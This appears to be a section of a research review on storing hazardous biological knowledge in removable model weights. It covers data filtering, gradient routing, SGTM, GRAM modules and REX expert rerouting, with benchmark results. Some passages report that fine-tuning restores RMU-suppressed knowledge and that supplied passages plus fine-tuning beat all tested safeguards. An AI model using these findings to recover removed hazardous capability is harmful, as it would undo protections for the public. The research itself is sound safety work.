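When gradient ascent badly damages general knowledge, the cause is also ambiguous. That knowledge may be entangled with the hazardous material, or the method may be crude. The bounds on erasure described earlier don't settle which explanation is right. A clearer test needs a comparison model trained similarly but without the hazardous material, which researchers can build only if they control the training data.

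## Training models so that hazardous knowledge is stored apart

Developers who control a model's training can direct what it learns about a hazardous subject into a small set of weights and then delete those weights. In small models, this removed almost all knowledge of biology and did little damage to knowledge of unrelated subjects, but it did more damage to medicine and chemistry. In a controlled experiment, unlearning also usually did less damage in models that represented biology more separately.

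### Leaving the hazardous text out

The simplest option is to filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats.

Their filter first searches each document for terms from a blocklist. The list has about 6,000 entries, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, one of the groups involved. If a document contains at least two of the terms, a small classifier either keeps or discards it. Screening took less than 1% of the compute used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the main training set.

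O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology. The models trained on filtered data also resisted learning the missing material during up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller effect from a test at the AI company Anthropic, which filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the model's advantage over guessing, and scores on harmless tests did not fall significantly. But the unfiltered model had so little hazardous knowledge that this is a weak test of separability. With more aggressive filtering, the main losses were in harmless chemistry and biology.

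Filters can also remove individual tokens from a document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), this made models with 1.8 billion parameters 7,000 times less compute-efficient at learning medicine. The effect grew with model size.

If a filter misses a hazardous document, ordinary training can spread the document's contents through the whole model. Filtering also produces only one version of the model, so a developer who wants vetted researchers to have the hazardous knowledge must train a second version. Storing that knowledge in removable weights could help with both problems.

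### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. The training algorithm computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights to reduce the model's error on that example. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the example's label. Where the mask is zero, the example does not change the weights.

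Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then rebuilds the images. Digits share many features, and an ordinary network trained only on 0–4 could also rebuild 5–9. They used images of 0–4 to train only the first 16 numbers and images of 5–9 to train only the last 16, and added a penalty on large values. A separate decoder could then rebuild 5–9 from the last 16 numbers, but for 0–4 it produced almost the same image every time.

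The result doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues, because the labels and architecture supply information that unlabelled data lack. The label identifies each example's group, and the mask determines where the network may store what it learns from that group. But the researchers impose this division rather than discover it, so its quality depends on the labels.

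Results on hazardous knowledge were more mixed. In a language model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 MLP units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the model's loss by 1.69 on biology papers related to threats and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the immediate damage was not selective. After they briefly fine-tuned the model on web text and then retrained it on two of the biology papers, its loss was still 0.18 higher on the biology papers and 0.03 higher on web text than before the deletion.

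### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. The original method blocked gradients at the activations of a few layers, which disturbed training elsewhere and still let the target examples change some shared weights. SGTM computes all the gradients normally, then sets the gradients of the protected weights to zero in every layer.

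In a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in each layer for biology. Let θ_B be these weights and θ_R all the others. The treatment of an article depends on its label:

| Training example | Forward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All weights active | θ_B only |
| Labelled as another subject | θ_B set to zero | θ_R only |
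| Unlabelled | All weights active | Both |

For a biology article, the model predicts each token with all its weights. If g_B is the gradient for the biology weights and η is the step size, the update is

θ_B → θ_B − ηg_B

θ_R → θ_R

The biology weights can therefore make use of grammar and general knowledge stored in θ_R without adding any biology to it.

When an article is labelled as another subject, the model makes its predictions with the biology weights, θ_B, switched off. This trains θ_R to work alone, so deleting θ_B later causes less disruption. Only 10% of the non-biology articles were used this way. The model trained on the other 90% in the ordinary way, as unlabelled articles. After training, the developer permanently sets θ_B to zero.

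### Why unlabelled examples also change the designated weights

Some unlabelled articles contain biology, and nothing stops them from changing θ_R. Yet most of what the model learns from such examples seems to end up in the designated weights, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They propose that it happens in three steps:

1. Labelled examples create useful features in the designated weights.
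2. Those features also help the model predict similar unlabelled examples, so its error on them falls.
3. With less error left to correct, the other weights have less reason to learn the same features.

A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose a prediction is w_B + w_R, the correct value is 1, and training changes both weights equally until the error is zero. If both weights start at zero, each reaches 0.5, so deleting w_B leaves half of the knowledge. If labelled examples have already raised w_B to 0.9, unlabelled examples raise each weight by only 0.05, so deleting w_B leaves 5% of the knowledge.

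This explanation requires the designated weights to be active on unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues compared gradient routing with DEMix, a design that switches off its target module for those examples, and found no absorption in DEMix. In another test, they routed only the token "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream, but that coordinate also became associated with "Sacramento", "Oregon" and "Texas".

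Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients of a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. With all masks off, Spanish text changed the designated weights much more, relative to their size, than English text did. But the two languages changed the other weights by similar amounts, so larger gradients from Spanish text throughout the model can't explain the whole effect.

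They also measured how much Spanish leaked into the rest of the model. When 20% of the Spanish text had no label, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. A filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 100% by definition. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But it could be higher in a realistic case, because hazardous biology is much harder to tell from medicine than Spanish is from English.

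### What deleting the biology weights cost

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two data filters on Wikipedia. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table expresses each model's loss as a compute penalty, where 38% means an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 38% less training compute.

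| Subject | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

SGTM removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter. The filtered models did better than an ordinary model on general knowledge because they were trained on a larger amount of general text with the same compute.

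The SGTM model had trained on every medicine and chemistry article, but on these neighbouring subjects it performed as if it had been trained with over a third less compute. Absorption is a likely reason. When a medical article draws on biology, the designated weights help predict it, so some medical knowledge may end up in weights that the developer later deletes.

Shilov and colleagues emphasise that SGTM had a higher biology loss than the filters at any given loss on neighbouring subjects. This compares the finished SGTM model with filtered models partway through training. A developer can also choose the finished weak-filter model, which kept far more knowledge of neighbouring subjects and a little more biology. SGTM is the better choice only if removing that remaining biology matters more than losing the extra knowledge of neighbouring subjects, or if the labels miss more biology than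 they did here.

The removal of biology knowledge was hard to reverse. The SGTM model needed 92 million tokens of biology fine-tuning to return to an ordinary model's biology loss, the same as the strict-filter model, while a model unlearned with RMU needed only 13 million. But among models with equal general knowledge, the SGTM model's biology loss initially fell faster than the weak-filter model's, which suggests that some of the removal was superficial.

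Strict separation also weakened the full model. SGTM already had an 85% compute penalty on biology before deletion, so the full model would have been of little use to a vetted biologist. A looser version also let biology articles update some shared weights. Its penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% afterwards, so it removed less biology knowledge than strict separation did but left the full model more useful.

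### A direct test of entanglement

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tests whether entanglement itself makes unlearning more damaging by changing the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods fixed.

They trained six models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, using SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training steps. They put the SGTM steps at the end because absorption would have produced strong separation from even a few steps spread evenly through training. They kept the biology weights because they wanted to change how separate the knowledge was, not remove it.

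To check the separation, they took 1,024 test examples and averaged each one's final-layer activations into a vector of length one. They then compared the vectors for different subjects in three ways:

- The variance entanglement score compares the spread within each group with the distance between the groups.
- Maximum mean discrepancy measures how different two distributions are, using their averages after a nonlinear transformation.
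- The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far one group's points would have to move to match the other's, averaged over 512 random projections.

All three showed biology separating further from other subjects as the share of SGTM steps rose, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. Biology also separated from its neighbours (medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment), by about two-thirds as much. The neighbours separated from the remaining subjects only a quarter to a third as much as biology did.

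Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to each model. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology, especially for tokens that the model predicts confidently, while training normally on retained text. Weight divergence regularisation also trains on retained text, but pushes the weights away from their original values. The third method was RMU. They ran each method with four to six settings and five random seeds per setting.

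The table compares the models at equal forgetting, after each model's biology loss had risen by 0.4 from its own starting point. It shows how many times greater the damage was to the model without SGTM than to the most separate models.

| Unlearning method | Unrelated subjects | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 | About 4 |
| RMU | About 4 | No clear order |
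| Weight divergence | 1.3 | Same order, uncertain |

No method trained on neighbouring subjects, so nothing protected them directly. Under weighted gradient ascent, separation still helped them as much as it helped unrelated subjects. The RMU results are harder to interpret because RMU did very little damage to any model. It damaged unrelated subjects about a hundredth as much as weight divergence did, so even a fourfold difference was small in absolute terms. The 20% model was also an exception under RMU, with damage as low as in the most separate models. For weight divergence, the models' error ranges overlapped.

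Wybitul and colleagues caution that changing the training procedure may have changed other properties of the models besides entanglement. For example, SGTM concentrates biology knowledge in a few weights, which could make it easier to damage even if the activations were no more separate. The models may also have started with different amounts of biology knowledge. Shilov and colleagues found that full masking weakens this knowledge before any deletion, so a rise of 0.4 in loss may not mean the same amount of forgetting in every model. The random seeds varied only the unlearning, so the evidence comes from six trained models, which fall into two clusters.

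Even so, this is stronger evidence than a correlation between angles and side effects, because changing how a model learned biology changed how much other knowledge it lost, even though the data and unlearning methods were the same. The 1.3-fold result also shows that separation doesn't help every method equally.

### Removable modules

Weights set aside in advance can also hold several subjects, each in its own part of the model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small MLP modules beside the main MLP in each layer. A model with 800 million parameters had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Training on virology, for example, used both the main MLP and the virology module, but updated the shared weights only half the time and the module every time. The developer can later switch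 any combination of modules on or off.

When all the data was labeled, the method, called GRAM, worked nearly as well as training a separate model on filtered data for each of five versions, and it took one training run instead of five. Training a single model on filtered data and then adding a small adapter for each subject worked about as well, but did worse when the researchers switched on several adapters at once.

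GRAM's advantage was clearer when half of the training data had no label. Roland and colleagues measured what fraction of an ordinary model's training would produce the same loss as the model being tested. On the removed subjects, this fraction was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. General language ability also helps a model predict virology papers, so a value of 0.60 does not mean that the model kept 60% of its virology. In an earlier test on children's stories, a model that had never seen one of the story categories still scored 0.65 on it.

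The team repeated the comparison with complete labels, using models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and GRAM's results were close to filtering's at every size. As the models grew, their performance on the removed knowledge fell further behind an ordinary model's, while their performance on the retained knowledge stayed close to it. But the team trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes, and GRAM's result for retained virology at 5 billion parameters was anomalous.

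### Moving knowledge after training

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to move the hazardous knowledge of an already trained model into new, removable parts. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small MLPs called experts and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

REX finds the experts that hazardous text activates more than general text does, and adds copies of eight of them to each layer. It weakens the originals, then continues training so that hazardous text updates only the new experts, while general text updates only the old ones, with the new experts switched off. Penalties also train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts. The developer then removes these experts and uses RMU to suppress any hazardous knowledge that remains.

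The team tested REX on three open models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy on WMDP biology questions, where guessing scores about 25%. Fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of general instructions with life-science material removed.

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts removed | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
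| New experts removed, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| The same, then fine-tuned | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| After RMU, fine-tuned with the new experts attached, then removed | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| RMU on the original, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

Removing the experts by itself eliminated only 16–35% of the models' advantage over guessing. In Intern-S2, removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts hardly changed the score, so the new experts did hold something specific to biology. RMU suppressed most of the remaining advantage, but fine-tuning Qwen and Intern-S2 returned their scores almost exactly to the level measured after removing the experts alone. Fine-tuning therefore restored the knowledge that RMU had suppressed but not the knowledge that REX had moved.

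Jin and colleagues got the lowest scores after fine-tuning when they kept the new experts attached while fine-tuning. The router could then send text related to biology to those experts, and removing them afterward also removed the resulting changes. Only someone who has the experts can fine-tune this way, so the fourth row is probably a better guide to what users could recover by fine-tuning a released model themselves.

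Removing biology from the base models lowered MMLU scores by 4.0 to 5.6 points. Ten biology and health subjects, which make up 15% of MMLU, accounted for 57–75% of that decline. REX removed knowledge more durably than RMU alone, but it did much more damage to related knowledge. In Intern-S2, accuracy on the ten subjects was 68.2% after REX and 85.8% after RMU alone. On all other subjects, it was 83.2% after REX and 84.2% after RMU alone.

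### Where dual-use knowledge has to go

All these methods need someone to label hazardous text before the relevant training begins. Absorption can compensate for missing labels, but not for a wrong idea of what is hazardous. If a developer recognises a new danger after training, the related knowledge will not be in the designated weights, and the developer will have to train again or use a method like REX.

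Most of the experiments also use a broader division than developers need. Shilov and colleagues label all of biology as the target, and Roland and colleagues target virology literature as a whole. A developer would want to separate the few facts and procedures that mainly help an attacker from the rest of virology. Labels can supply the information that unsupervised learning lacks, but a label for all of virology doesn't distinguish those facts and procedures from the rest.

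Some facts, such as how a virus enters human cells, serve both harmful and legitimate purposes, which makes it hard to decide where to store them. If they are only in the removable weights, deleting those weights removes them from the public version, but if they are anywhere else, they remain available to attackers. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one ability may necessarily harm another that depends on it, and argue only that gradient routing could make the trade-off more efficient.

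The drawbacks and benefits at frontier scale are unknown. SGTM's 5% compute penalty on general knowledge would be expensive in a very large training run, and GRAM makes training more complicated. The SGTM and GRAM studies measure loss on text, not performance on tasks, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether later safety training would preserve the separation. REX has been tested on larger models and after fine-tuning, but it starts from knowledge that training has already mixed together.

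Separate storage also does not protect against hazardous information that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions along with passages that contained the answers, and the models answered well because they could still read and reason about biology. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text prevented this. But no model they tested withstood an attack that combined a supplied passage with fine-tuning.
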